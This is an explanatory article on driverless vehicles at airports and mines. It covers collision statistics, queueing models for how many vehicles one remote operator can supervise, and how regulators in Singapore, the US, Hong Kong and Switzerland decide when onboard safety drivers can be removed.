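Rain can cause driverless vehicles to collide even when their routes are known. In March 2019, two driverless trucks collided at BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia after heavy rain. According to Mining Technology, BHP said the road had become slick and one truck had slid into the other. The loaded truck was travelling at 27 km/h and the empty one at 14 km/h. No workers were nearby.

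Braking distance on a slippery road is v²/(2μg), where v is the vehicle's speed, μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, and g is gravitational acceleration. With a μ of 0.5, a vehicle at 27 km/h needs about 6 m to brake to a stop. If mud reduces μ to 0.1, it needs about 29 m. An operator cannot shorten that distance by ordering a stop, so the control room needs to lower the speed limit or call the vehicles in beforehand. Mining Technology noted that the state's code of practice at the time offered only a general statement about suspending operations in bad weather.

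A month before, two driverless trucks belonging to the mining company Fortescue had collided at low speed. Commenting on its enquiries, the regulator stressed that control room operators, some of them in distant Perth, must make sound decisions and that it was "critical that local conditions are verified", according to the Australian trucking site Fully Loaded. That advice would also have applied to the Hong Kong officer in August, who needed to verify only the position of a parked tractor.

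### Why two collisions do not give a collision rate

Both of Hong Kong's publicised collisions involved buses, but the 3 million km is the distance covered by its whole driverless fleet. Dividing that distance by two to get one collision every 1.5 million km is therefore misleading. According to The Standard, the airport had 47 driverless tractors, eight patrol cars and six buses in June 2025. Chiu reported that Hong Kong's chief executive, John Lee, told reporters the fleet had covered about 2.3 million km by then.

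The authority has published a separate distance for its patrol cars, which had covered more than 68,000 km by 2022, according to Airport Authority Hong Kong's *Autonomous Patrol Cars with Video Analytics at Hong Kong International Airport* (2022). It does not seem to have published one for the buses, so their share can only be guessed. The first bus began work on 12 May 2023 and ran 12 hours a day, according to RTHK's *Driverless staff bus starts running at airport* (2023). The authority added others later.

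That was 830 days before the August collision. The table compares low and high guesses for the buses with the result based on the whole fleet's distance. The average speeds include time at stops.

| Assumption | Distance | Distance per publicised collision |
|---|---|---|
| One bus throughout, averaging 5 km/h | 50,000 km | 25,000 km |
| Six buses throughout, averaging 15 km/h | 900,000 km | 450,000 km |
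| All driverless vehicles, to June 2025 | 2.3 million km | 1.15 million km |

The two guesses for the buses differ by a factor of 18, but both give a much higher collision rate than the whole fleet's distance does.

Even an exact distance would leave a large uncertainty, because two is such a small number. If collisions happen independently and at a constant rate, the probability of seeing k of them is

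P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

where μ is the number to expect over that distance. After two collisions, the 95% confidence interval for μ runs from about 0.24 to 7.2. The true rate could therefore be about eight times lower than the simple division suggests, or more than three and a half times higher.

The count of two may also be too low. Photographs of both collisions appeared online, and RTHK said that the authority gave its June account in response to media enquiries. A tractor that scrapes a barrier at night with nobody nearby might never reach the news. Buses made up about a tenth of the driverless fleet, so if every vehicle were equally likely to collide with something, the chance that both collisions would involve buses would be only about 1%. This suggests that buses collide more often than tractors or that their collisions get more attention, but the published information does not show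 which.

The airport has had trouble with incident reports before, on its driverless passenger train. In November 2023, a young girl stepped into the gap between the platform and a carriage, and other passengers pulled her out. The authority found no evidence of a cover-up, but it disciplined staff for failing to report the accident in time and document it properly, according to the Bangkok Post. It later changed its procedures so that staff would log such incidents properly, as Airport Authority Hong Kong's *AAHK Enhances Mechanism of Safety-Related Incident Reporting and Investigation* (2024) explains. The case shows that an incident involving a passenger could go without a proper record at the airport, though it does not show that anyone has failed to report a bus collision.

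Distance driven is also a poor measure of risk for these accidents. The June collision involved two driverless vehicles, and the number of possible pairs grows faster than the fleet. Increasing a fleet by 15%, from 61 vehicles to 70, increases the number of pairs by 32%, from 1,830 to 2,415. Not every pair shares a road, but a collision rate per kilometre from a small fleet could still underestimate the rate for a larger one.

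To judge the August collision, it would help to know how often staff told a stopped vehicle to resume. One collision a year would be a low error rate if each of the 61 vehicles needed one such command a day, or about 22,000 a year, but a serious warning if the whole fleet needed only one a day, or 365 a year. The authority could get the number from its control centre's records but has not published it.

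Comparing driverless vehicles with human drivers is difficult for the same reason. In July 2026, a luggage trailer with a human driver hit a bus carrying passengers from an HK Express flight on Hong Kong's south apron. At least five people had minor injuries, according to Ma (2026) in *At least 5 injured in crash between bus and luggage trailer*. That crash hurt more people than the airport's two driverless bus collisions combined, but the driverless buses happened to be empty. To compare the two, the airport would need to know how far its human drivers travel on the same roads and how many collisions they have, including minor scrapes.

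No airport appears to have publicly reported a collision involving a driverless vehicle in 2026, up to early October. That is mildly encouraging, as more of these vehicles are now in service, but airports generally do not publish regular incident figures for them. Reporting elsewhere shows that they could. WorkSafe WA's *Reportable incidents* includes events at mines that injured nobody, such as a vehicle that rolled 4.8 m backwards before its operator steered it into a wall. According to The Standard, Hong Kong's Transport Department requires monthly reports on the fully driverless trials on Airport Island's public roads that it approved in July 2026, and an electronic data recorder in every vehicle. The department has not said whether it will publish the reports.

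## How many vehicles one operator can supervise

Tallinn has one remote supervisor per shuttle, so removing the safety driver moves a job to the control room rather than eliminating it. Auve Tech is developing systems that would let one supervisor oversee several shuttles, according to AviationPros, and Zurich Airport has a similar aim for its buses.

One operator at Changi Airport monitors both of its driverless baggage tractors, according to The Straits Times' *Changi Airport deploys AVs as driverless baggage tractors between T1 and T4* (2026). A tractor drives round an obstacle by itself if it has enough room, and alerts the operator if the path is blocked. The operator can order an emergency stop but cannot steer the tractor remotely, which the airport ruled out over cybersecurity concerns. Someone on site may therefore have to clear the obstacle.

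Hong Kong's airport has by far the largest of these fleets but does not appear to have published how many vehicles each operator supervises. That number will matter more as the fleet grows. Steven Yiu of the airport authority told Higgins, who writes for *International Airport Review*, that the fleet would grow from around 70 vehicles to 100 by the end of 2026 and to 200 a few years later.

Ratios from public roads are easy to misread. In Singapore, a fleet manager at the transport company ComfortDelGro oversees five driverless vehicles from a control centre, according to The Straits Times' *No hands on steering wheel, but fully alert*, but each vehicle also carries one of the 12 safety operators he manages. The Hong Kong Transport Department's *Conditions of Pilot Licence* (2026) allows up to 20 cars on Airport Island to run without passengers and with only a remote backup operator. Hong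 Kong's transport secretary, Mable Chan, said that Baidu, which runs the trial, had built a local team of several dozen people. That number includes engineers and maintenance staff, so it doesn't show how many cars each operator watches.

### What a higher ratio saves

A job that someone must do around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sickness. This may be where Yiu's estimate of four driving positions saved per tractor comes from. A desk in the control room needs the same 4.2 people. If one operator supervises r vehicles, the share of driving jobs that the airport removes is therefore

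1 − 1/r

The table applies this to 24 vehicles, the number Changi plans to have by 2027. It assumes they all run day and night, and it rounds up the number of desks.

| Vehicles per operator | Share of driving jobs removed | Desks for 24 vehicles | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 24 | 101 |
| 2 | 50% | 12 | 50 |
| 5 | 80% | 5 | 21 |
| 10 | 90% | 3 | 13 |
| 20 | 95% | 2 | 8 |

Most of the staff savings come from the first increases in vehicles per operator. Going from two to five saves 29 people, while going from ten to 20 saves only about five. An airport therefore has a strong reason to exceed Tallinn's ratio, but much less reason to aim for 20.

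The table leaves out the engineers who maintain the vehicles and the teams who go out to them. Changi had certified ten remote operators by January 2026, enough to fill just over two desks around the clock if they did nothing else. At its present ratio, Changi would need about 50 operators for the full fleet. The effect on staffing is small for now, because the airport will still have 75 conventional tractors for each driverless one after six more driverless tractors start work.

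### Requests for help as a queue

How many vehicles one operator can help depends on how often they need help and how long each request takes. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a waiting time from these two numbers. Let λ be the number of requests per hour from the whole fleet, and μ the number one operator could handle in an hour of constant work. The simplest model assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, and that handling times are exponentially distributed, so most are short and a few are long.

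One operator is then busy for a share λ/μ of the time, and a request waits on average

W₁ = λ / (μ(μ − λ))

before the operator starts on it. If two operators share one queue, the average wait is

W₂ = λ² / (μ(4μ² − λ²))

Suppose an airport has 20 vehicles, each vehicle asks for help once an hour, and each request takes two minutes. These inputs are invented because no airport has published real ones. Requests then arrive at a rate of λ = 20 per hour, and one operator can handle μ = 30 per hour. A single operator is busy 67% of the time, and a request waits four minutes on average. With two operators, the average wait is 15 seconds.

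The simple model overstates how long vehicles wait for a single operator, because it includes new requests from vehicles that are already stopped. The third column of the next table corrects for this.

| Vehicles | One operator, simple model | One operator, corrected | Two operators, simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 min | 46 s | 3 s |
| 15 | 2 min | 1.5 min | 8 s |
| 20 | 4 min | 2.5 min | 15 s |
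| 25 | 10 min | 4.3 min | 25 s |
| 30 | grows without limit | 7.2 min | 40 s |

An operator who is idle for a third of the shift may still not have room for more vehicles, because the wait for an operator rises much faster than the size of the fleet. Even in the corrected version, going from 20 vehicles to 30 nearly triples the wait. At 20 vehicles, a second operator would be idle two-thirds of the time, but that spare capacity keeps the wait short. It also keeps more vehicles working. In the simple model, an average of two vehicles are standing still at any moment with one operator, and 0.75 with two.

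At the same ratio of vehicles to operators, requests wait less time in a larger control room because whichever operator is free can take the next one. In the simple model, a request waits 1.6 minutes when two operators share 40 vehicles, compared with four minutes when each has 20 vehicles of their own. CAAS recommends a central control centre that houses the monitoring stations of every company running driverless vehicles at an airport. This would shorten waits only if operators could help each other's vehicles, and the same guidance requires them to be trained on each specific vehicle model.

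Long requests lengthen waits more than the average handling time suggests. Suppose nine requests in ten take one minute and the tenth takes 11, because the operator has to find out who owns a parked truck. The average is still two minutes, but in the simple model with one operator, the wait rises from four minutes to six and a half. An airport that records only its average handling time would miss this increase.

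Changi's arrangement adds another queue, for the team on site. If one request in ten needs a visit and each visit takes 20 minutes, 20 vehicles need two visits an hour. A single team is then busy 67% of the time, like the single operator above, but the average wait for the team is 40 minutes because each visit takes ten times as long as an operator's task. A second team would cut the wait to two and a half minutes. In this example, the airport would gain far more from a second team than from a second operator.

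The number of requests also depends on which jobs an airport gives its vehicles. Yiu told Higgins that Hong Kong sometimes splits a process so that people do the complex part and vehicles do the repetitive part. That should reduce the requests from each vehicle, but it also keeps more people working outside the control room.

Tallinn's figures suggest that the need to help vehicles doesn't explain its ratio of one operator per shuttle. If its 99.9% autonomy rate is a share of driving time, an operator supervising 20 such shuttles would spend only 2% of a shift intervening. For the rest of the shift, the operator would watch the shuttles and be available if something went wrong.

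### When every vehicle stops at once

The model's weakest assumption is that requests are independent. A cloudburst, a network fault or a faulty software update can stop a whole fleet within a minute. If N vehicles stop together, c operators share them equally and each takes s minutes, the operators reach the last vehicles after

T = s(N/c − 1)

If 20 vehicles stop at once and each needs two minutes of an operator's time, the last one waits 38 minutes for help with one operator and 18 minutes with two. Clearing the queue takes even longer, because vehicles that are moving again continue to need help at their usual rate. A rough calculation with one operator gives 66 minutes.

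A large control room has no advantage here, because all the operators are busy at once and can't help each other. Ten operators with 200 vehicles, the fleet size Hong Kong is considering, would also need 38 minutes to reach them all. To reach all 20 vehicles in the example within five minutes, an airport would need seven operators, about one for every three vehicles, and most of those operators would have nothing to do on a normal day.

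Relying only on more operators to handle stopped vehicles is expensive. Operators can deal with the most dangerous stops first, such as a bus blocking a fire route, and leave a bus in a parking bay until last. They could also release several vehicles with one command, but a mistaken command would then move all of them, so each vehicle would have to check its surroundings before moving.

If the network fails and staff have to go out to the vehicles, the control room cannot lock the vehicles in place. Each vehicle therefore needs a switch on the outside so that the person beside it can lock it.

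CAAS requires contingency plans for heavy rain, failed communications, a failed control centre and the absence of the remote operator. But its list of scenarios for testing the control room doesn't include many vehicles needing help at once. An airport could easily add that test by stopping its fleet on a closed road and timing how long the operators take to restart it.

### The San Francisco power cut

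A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how quickly such a backlog can form. It left about 130,000 customers without electricity and put out traffic lights across a large part of the city. Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo gave its own explanation a few days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day. The power cut caused a spike in requests for confirmation, and the resulting backlog delayed some replies.

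Waymo did not say how many requests there were or how long the cars waited. If cars had sent a request at one crossing in ten, the power cut would have produced about 700 extra requests, many within the same few hours. Even cars that crossed most dark junctions without a request could have produced this many, because so many cars met the same problem together.

This is Waymo's account of its own failure, so it may leave out other causes, though Waymo does admit that its own procedure contributed to the traffic jams. The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. Its remedy was to tell the cars when there is a power cut, so that they can cross with fewer requests.

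That remedy reduces demand on the remote staff, which is probably the right approach, but it also removes a human check in unusual conditions. Waymo can use data from millions of kilometres of driving to judge whether its cars need that check, while an airport with two buses has much less evidence to justify removing it.

An airport has few traffic lights, but one closed service road could have a similar effect by blocking every tractor that uses it.

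### Attention over a long shift

A single operator may also fail to notice a problem. The classic experiment on this is from Norman Mackworth's *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), which grew out of wartime concern about radar operators. Participants spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, one per second. They had to press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened twelve times in each half-hour.

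Mackworth's participants missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second. The share then levelled off, at about 28% in the last half-hour. He also found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest largely avoided the decline in performance.

A control room is more varied than a blank dial, so the decline may be slower there. But Mackworth's participants had something to detect every two and a half minutes on average. A remote operator may go days without seeing a vehicle make a dangerous mistake that raises no alert, and people tend to miss rare events more often than frequent ones.

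In Singapore, one of ComfortDelGro's safety operators told The Straits Times that he gets up to stretch every two hours. That helps with sitting for long hours, but in Mackworth's experiment most of the decline in vigilance happened within the first hour. CAAS suggests technology that detects inattention, regular alertness checks or structured schedules of work and rest, but gives no maximum time at the desk. If operators alternated half-hours as Mackworth's participants did, continuous watching would need twice as many people, unless they could do other useful work in between.

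### Switching between vehicles

Most experiments on supervising several vehicles have used simulated drones. Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005), in *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, had 36 licensed pilots fly one or two drones while searching for targets and watching for system faults. Some pilots had no help, some had audio alerts for faults, and some had an autopilot. Both kinds of help improved performance overall. The alerts helped pilots both notice faults and fly the mission, presumably because the pilots no longer had to keep checking the gauges.

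*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) estimates how many drones one operator can supervise. A simple estimate divides the time a drone can be left alone by the time it needs from the operator, and adds one. Cummings and Mitchell also counted the time drones spend waiting, including while the operator works out what is happening or fails to notice that a drone needs attention. This lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. The number still fell by 36% in a highly automated system where the operator mainly dealt with exceptions. Loss of situation awareness was the main cause of the delays.

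In the airport example, a vehicle runs for 58 minutes of each hour and needs help for two, so the simple estimate allows 30 vehicles per operator. A 36% reduction would lower that to 19, and a 67% reduction to ten. These percentages are for drones, and a stopped bus can usually wait more safely than an aircraft in flight. They show that simple estimates can be too high, but they don't set a rule for airports.

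In the simple queueing model, even a short delay in switching between vehicles makes waits much longer. If an operator needs ten extra seconds to understand each new scene, a two-minute request takes 8% longer. With one operator and 20 vehicles, the average wait then rises by about 40%, from 4 minutes to 5.6.

### Alerts or continuous watching

Changi calls the operator when a vehicle needs help. This uses people where they are most useful, and the drone experiment suggests that reliable alerts free attention for other work. It also lets one operator supervise many vehicles, because a vehicle that is driving normally takes none of the operator's time.

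An operator who relies on alerts can miss a mistake that raises none, such as a bus driving towards a fallen wire. Continuous watching is meant to catch such mistakes, but one person cannot watch several vehicles continuously. An operator who looks at each of 20 vehicles for ten seconds returns to the same one every 200 seconds, in which time a vehicle moving at 30 km/h covers almost 1.7 km. If a vehicle makes a mistake that lasts ten seconds, the operator has only about a 10% chance of looking at it during that time. With two vehicles, the operator looks away from each for only ten seconds at a time, but having one operator for every two vehicles saves only half the jobs.

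Adding more alerts is also only a partial solution. An operator who receives dozens of needless ones may start to clear them without looking closely, and each one makes everyone else in the queue wait longer. An airport would do better to add a few alerts that do not depend on the vehicle detecting the problem itself. CAAS already wants an alert when a vehicle leaves its route, and the control centre could also check whether a vehicle has slowed down for a closed lane.

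Operators can then watch when it is most likely to matter. The control room could automatically show an operator a vehicle's camera feeds as the vehicle approaches an aircraft stand or a new diversion, and have the operator check something specific, such as whether the stand is clear. A short task with a definite answer should hold attention better than an hour of watching an empty road. But these checks also create requests, as Waymo's confirmation checks did, so the vehicles need a way to continue or wait safely when many requests arrive at once.

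CAAS sets no maximum number of vehicles per operator in its shorter test programme, provided the operator can show that they manage them all safely. For an airport that now has one or two vehicles per operator, five is a reasonable next step because it already removes 80% of the driving jobs. Before going beyond five, the airport should measure the average and longest waits on both a normal day and its worst day.

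## What regulators require before the onboard driver is removed

An airport needs permission to run driverless vehicles without a safety driver before it can measure how long they wait for help. Regulators want a human involved for three separate reasons. The vehicle's driving may not be proven reliable, someone has to get it moving again after a stop, and a person or company has to answer for any harm it causes.

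Where a person needs to be depends on the reason for having one. Someone who is there because the driving is unreliable must be able to brake almost at once, which is easiest from inside the vehicle. Someone who helps a bus past a parked truck can work from a control room, and whoever answers for an accident can be anywhere. Good test results can therefore justify taking the safety driver off the bus. But even a bus that drives perfectly can get stuck behind a truck, and good driving doesn't determine who pays if someone is hurt.

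### Singapore's staged tests

Singapore publishes unusually detailed requirements for airports. In July 2025 its aviation regulator, CAAS, issued guidance that replaced a May 2023 version and added full test programmes. The guidance is an advisory circular, which describes practices that CAAS accepts as evidence that an airport complies with the law but is not itself law. The airport company approves each vehicle and route, and it should suspend any vehicle that exceeds the company's own limit on infractions.

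A vehicle without a record of safe driving at other airports or on public roads goes through five phases. The distances below combine day and night driving. The last two columns show how often the vehicle could still have incidents even if it had none during the phase.

| Phase | Setting | Remote operator | Minimum distance | Upper bound per 1,000 km (95% confidence) | Same as one incident per |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
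| Initial | Closed area, empty | No | 1,000 km | 2.99 | 330 km |
| 1 | Live routes, empty | No | 2,500 km | 1.19 | 830 km |
| 2 | Live routes, loaded | No | 27,500 km | 0.109 | 9,200 km |
| 3 | Live routes, empty | Yes | 5,000 km | 0.599 | 1,700 km |
| 4 | Live routes, loaded | Yes | 5,000 km | 0.599 | 1,700 km |

Someone stays on board through all five phases, so the vehicle makes its first trip without a safety driver only after passing them. From phase 3, a remote operator works alongside the person on board.

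The programme totals 41,000 km. Zurich's two buses, which together average about 800 km a month, would need more than four years to cover that. Identical vehicles can share the distance if each drives at least 500 km or 25 hours in every live phase, so the programme suits a fleet of tractors better than a pair of shuttles.

A vehicle passes phases 1 and 2 only if it contributes to no incidents, stays on its route, and never needs anyone to intervene to prevent an incident. Without the last condition, a poor vehicle could pass because an attentive safety driver caught its mistakes.

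Someone still has to decide which interventions prevented an incident. A safety driver who brakes because a tractor looks close may have avoided a collision or may only have been nervous, and the developer benefits if the braking is attributed to nerves. CAAS requires a camera facing the safety driver and a log of every override, so the airport can check why the driver intervened. The airport company also endorses the test reports, although it may want the vehicles in service. The regulator can ask for an on-site demonstration.

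### What 27,500 km without an incident proves

CAAS attributes its bounds to "statistical modelling" but does not give a formula. A standard formula reproduces all ten bounds in the CAAS table, five at 95% confidence and five at 50%, apart from small rounding differences, so the regulator probably used it.

Suppose a vehicle has r incidents per thousand km, at random and at a constant rate. The probability that it drives n thousand km without any is e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible at confidence C, set this probability equal to 1 − C and solve for r:

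r = −ln(1 − C)/n

For phase 2, n is 27.5 thousand km. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, so r is 3.0/27.5, or 0.109 incidents per thousand km. That is one incident per 9,200 km.

This is an upper bound, and the vehicle's actual rate may be far lower. At this upper bound of one incident per 9,200 km, a vehicle would have a 5% chance of completing phase 2 without an incident. The next table gives the chance for other rates.

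| True incident rate | Chance of a clean 27,500 km |
|---|---|
| One per 5,000 km | 0.4% |
| One per 9,200 km | 5% |
| One per 27,500 km | 37% |
| One per 100,000 km | 76% |
| One per million km | 97% |

Phase 2 therefore rejects bad vehicles well but can't reliably distinguish good ones from excellent ones. A vehicle with one incident per 100,000 km passes three times out of four, and one ten times safer passes only slightly more often.

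A fleet of 24 vehicles, each driving 100 km a day, would cover 876,000 km a year. At one incident per 9,200 km, it would have about 95 incidents a year, compared with fewer than one at one per million km. Many of the 95 might be trivial, because CAAS counts a scraped barrier or a departure from the planned route as an incident. The test does not measure how many would injure someone.

Showing an incident rate below one per million km at 95% confidence would take about 3 million km of driving without an incident. The guidance equates 27,500 km with 1,376 hours of driving, an average of 20 km/h. At that speed, one vehicle driving day and night would need 17 years, and 24 vehicles would need about eight and a half months. Hong Kong's fleet has covered roughly 3 million km, but it had two publicised collisions in that distance.

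If one incident occurs during the test, the vehicle would have to cover about 43,500 km in total, 16,000 km more than with none, to support the same bound of one incident per 9,200 km. The guidance allows the test to be extended after an unsatisfactory result but does not specify by how much. If a developer simply started again after each failure, a mediocre vehicle could eventually pass by luck. A vehicle with one incident per 10,000 km has about a 6% chance of passing on one attempt and a 28% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

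### The assumptions behind the bound

The calculation assumes that the vehicle stays the same, but developers often update their software. If an update changes how the vehicle analyses sensor data for safety-critical functions, CAAS may require the closed-area tests again, but not the later phases. Adjustments to acceleration, braking or turning radius don't require even the closed-area tests. This is practical, since few developers would fix a fault if every fix required another 27,500 km of driving. But after an update, the bound applies to an earlier version of the vehicle.

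A clean run is also good evidence of future safety only if conditions stay similar. A clean run during a dry month provides little evidence about the rainy season, which is presumably why the programme also tests separately in rain. A new route or a busier apron can raise the incident rate even if the vehicle hasn't changed.

The formula treats every kilometre as equally risky, which is a poor assumption near aircraft. For work away from the roads, such as loading cargo containers, CAAS counts cycles instead and wants 5,000 of them in phase 2. It doesn't state a bound on the incident rate for this work, but the same formula gives one incident per roughly 1,700 cycles. A tractor doing 20 cycles a day could therefore pass and still have an incident about every 12 weeks.

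Test results depend on the people as well as the vehicle. To keep the results consistent, the regulator wants the same pool of safety drivers and remote operators throughout the tests, with any replacements trained to the same standard. After launch the airport will hire more operators, and the test results are a less reliable guide to how a control room full of new staff will perform.

### Testing the control room

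Phase 3 tests whether the remote operators and their equipment can do the job. CAAS lists eight situations:

- the control centre's functions fail
- the vehicle's sensors fail
- its cameras fail
- it gets stuck behind an obstacle
- the control centre sends it an unsafe command, where this is relevant
- it operates in rain, if possible
- it operates at night, where this is relevant
- it goes outside its operational design domain

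The unsafe-command test checks that the vehicle refuses the command. The stuck-vehicle test checks the operator more than the software, because stopping behind an obstacle is the easy part. In the control-centre failure test, the vehicles must stop safely without an operator's help. This test is especially important at an airport with a shared control centre, which the regulator recommends. Sharing a room makes it easier for companies to coordinate when two fleets need the same road, but a fire alarm there could leave all the fleets unsupervised.

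A vehicle and its control centre must meet each requirement at least three times. Three successes show that they can handle a situation, but not how often they would fail. Even with a 63% chance of failure on each attempt, they would have a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Rare emergencies are expensive to rehearse hundreds of times, so the best way to gather more evidence would be to repeat trials of the most common situation, a stuck vehicle.

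In Phase 4, the control room works under normal schedules, but 5,000 km may include few requests for help. If a vehicle asked for help once every 100 km, the operators would handle about 50 requests. Even if they answered all 50 correctly, their error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. In Hong Kong, one wrong answer caused a bus to hit a parked tractor. A minimum number of requests would be a more useful requirement for remote operators than a minimum distance.

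Remote operators need the same airfield driving permit as people who drive at the airport, so they should know the airport's rules and layout. The vehicle's developer must also assess them as competent to operate the vehicle. The developer knows the vehicle best but also has an interest in starting the service, so it would be sensible to add an independent assessor.

An operator who returns to the vehicle after a long break should retake the practical test. The airport should also consider the number of vehicles when it decides how often to retest operators, because an operator who has managed three vehicles in a trial has not shown that they can manage ten. Doing so partly makes up for the shorter programme's lack of a fixed limit on vehicles per operator.

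### A shorter programme for vehicles with a record

To enter the shorter programme, vehicles must have served at other airports for a year, covered at least 46,000 km there and completed 43,500 cycles of any work away from the roads, without an incident attributable to them. Vehicles proven only on public roads need an extra safety assessment, which they can have only after at least a year and 100,000 km without such an incident.

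In Singapore these vehicles then have two periods of live operation, at least 12 weeks for the driving and at least eight weeks with the control centre. CAAS sets no minimum distance for either. In 12 weeks at their usual pace, Zurich's pair would cover about 2,200 km and Tallinn's shuttles about 12,000 km. With no incidents, Zurich's distance would support a bound of one incident per 730 km and Tallinn's a bound of one per 4,000 km. Adding vehicles does not shorten the 12 weeks, so the test covers at least some variation in weather and traffic. If CAAS required a distance instead, a large fleet could cover it in a few days.

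Most of the statistical evidence therefore has to come from the other airports. Driving 46,000 km without an incident supports a rate of at most one incident per 15,400 km, if someone there recorded every incident. The entry conditions do not exclude distance driven with a safety driver on board. They also cover only incidents, so a collision that a safety driver prevented would not count against the vehicle, although it would in Singapore's own tests.

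The ban on past incidents also penalises long experience. One incident in 3 million km would support an upper bound on the incident rate of about one per 630,000 km, which is far stronger evidence of safety than 46,000 km without an incident. Read strictly, though, the condition means that only the vehicle with the shorter record would qualify. It would presumably also exclude the model of bus that collided at a junction in Hong Kong in June 2025 because of a software fault. A limit on the incident rate would be a better test than a requirement of zero incidents.

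### Requirements after launch

CAAS wants every vehicle to record its position, speed, driving mode, faults and commands, along with front and rear video. It wants the airport to keep this data for at least 30 days. If a vehicle's recorder is full, the vehicle should come to a safe stop. In an accident, the recorder also has to save what the sensors detected from 90 seconds before it until 30 seconds after.

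That window suits a collision between moving vehicles. It may be too short for an accident like Hong Kong's second one, in which the bus had first waited for help. If the operator took two minutes to answer, the saved sensor data would begin after the bus had stopped and raised its alert. The list also omits a recording of the operator's screens, so investigators might know what the cameras filmed without knowing which view the operator had open. Thirty days is also short, because someone with a back injury may not claim until later. An airport could easily keep the data from every incident for longer.

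The companies that run the vehicles must send the airport a standard set of safety data every month. The airport looks for trends, and the regulator approves the airport's indicators and targets. An airport following this guidance should therefore hold most of the figures that outsiders lack, such as distance driven and number of incidents, but the guidance does not require it to publish them.

If early findings show that the automated driving directly caused an accident, every vehicle of the same model at the airport should stop as soon as possible. Service can resume if the vehicle did not contribute to the accident, if the cause does not affect the whole fleet, or once the airport is satisfied that the safety problems are solved. These rules work well for a software fault but less well for an operator's mistake, because the airport could restart service without changing a confusing command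 that led to the mistake.

### The United States still treats daily use as testing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airports, is much more cautious. In February 2024, it said in *Autonomous Ground Vehicle Systems (AGVS) Technology on Airports* that it had not authorised such vehicles for airside use at the airports it certifies or those bound by federal grant conditions. It supported tests only in a "controlled environment".

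*Testing and Demonstrating Autonomous Ground Vehicle Systems (AGVS) at Federally Obligated Airports* (2025) sets out the FAA's position since May 2025. Airports should use these vehicles only for tests and demonstrations, on aprons and in certain remote and landside areas. Runways and taxiways in use remain off limits. However, the definition of testing is broad enough to include a baggage tractor that works every day, if a human operator can regain "instantaneous control" when the automation fails.

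An American airport can therefore use a driverless tractor for daily work even though no one has approved it as a finished product. But the FAA does not specify a distance or an incident rate at which testing ends, so a developer cannot finish testing by meeting a set threshold, as it can in Singapore.

It is unclear whether a remote operator could meet the standard of instantaneous control. Read literally, the standard rules out control over a data link, because every command arrives with some delay. An operator like Changi's, who can stop a tractor but cannot steer it, might also not meet it. If the standard only requires someone to be able to stop the vehicle promptly, a remote operator might meet it, even one who cannot steer.

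The bulletin advises that when a vehicle works around moving aircraft, or around people and vehicles that are not part of the test, a trained human monitor should be in or near it and able to take control at any time. Zurich's buses would not follow this advice because, according to Swissinfo, their remote cockpit is in the Circle, a business and shopping centre opposite the airport. The FAA allows for later operation without human supervision, after the airport and the operator have thoroughly evaluated it, but does not describe what that evaluation should contain.

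A driverless vehicle also can't be an airport's only means of meeting a federal requirement. An airport that uses one to patrol its fence, for example, must still check the fence by its usual method wherever federal rules require a check. Doing both removes much of the saving for now, but it lets the airport find out what the vehicle misses.

The FAA adds a 25-item checklist, which airports may use before a test. It covers a procedure for a lost data link, a stopping mechanism that the human monitor can activate, and immediate notice to the airport if a vehicle leaves its course. It also includes making sure the fire service knows where the vehicle stores its fuel or battery. Vehicles that transmit by radio need an FAA study to show that they do not interfere with aviation equipment.

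No American standard appears to have replaced the bulletin by early October 2026. In June, an official listed human factors, complex operational testing, radio spectrum and cybersecurity among planned research topics, according to the FAA's *Autonomous Ground Vehicle Systems Research Presentation* (2026). *State-of-Technology Review* (2026), a US research report published in August, concluded from interviews and existing studies that airports can test these vehicles successfully, but described validation and regulatory compliance as challenges.

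### Approvals in Hong Kong, Switzerland and Estonia

When Hong Kong's airport proposed its first driverless tractors, the Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department had no international standard to apply, and the vehicles had no proven safety record. The department therefore worked out the acceptance criteria with the airport authority. The vehicles had to pass assessments of their positioning, obstacle detection and resilience before on-site trials. These began with a driver on board and gradually reduced the staff in the vehicle, while the department inspected the trials and reviewed the test reports.

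This involves the regulator more directly than in Singapore, where the airport company endorses the reports. But the department has not published distances or pass marks like Singapore's, so outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence was. In October 2024, the department asked the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, to work with the industry on common standards.

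A separate regulator, the Transport Department, oversees Hong Kong's public roads. In February 2026 it allowed remote operators to monitor the driverless cars on Airport Island, in addition to the backup operators inside them. On 23 July it approved tests with no backup operator inside, according to its *TD approves expansion of autonomous vehicles trial in North Lantau*. It cited test reports, several site inspections and no abnormalities so far, but did not give the distance driven. Cars on fully driverless tests must carry extra labels so that other drivers and pedestrians know not to look for eye contact with a driver.

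In the same announcement, the department kept the backup operators inside the cars on another trial route, between Tung Chung and Sunny Bay, and added remote operators there. It approved removing the onboard operators on one set of roads but required the trial to repeat the earlier stage on the next route, which is sensible because success on one route may not carry over to another.

Switzerland has used a similar overlap on public roads. The Swiss Federal Roads Office describes a goods delivery trial on 67 km of road in which a safety driver first monitors the vehicle from the driver's seat. An operator then takes over the main monitoring, while the safety driver stays in the driver's seat as a fallback. Next the safety driver moves to the passenger seat, and in the last phase the vehicle drives with nobody on board.

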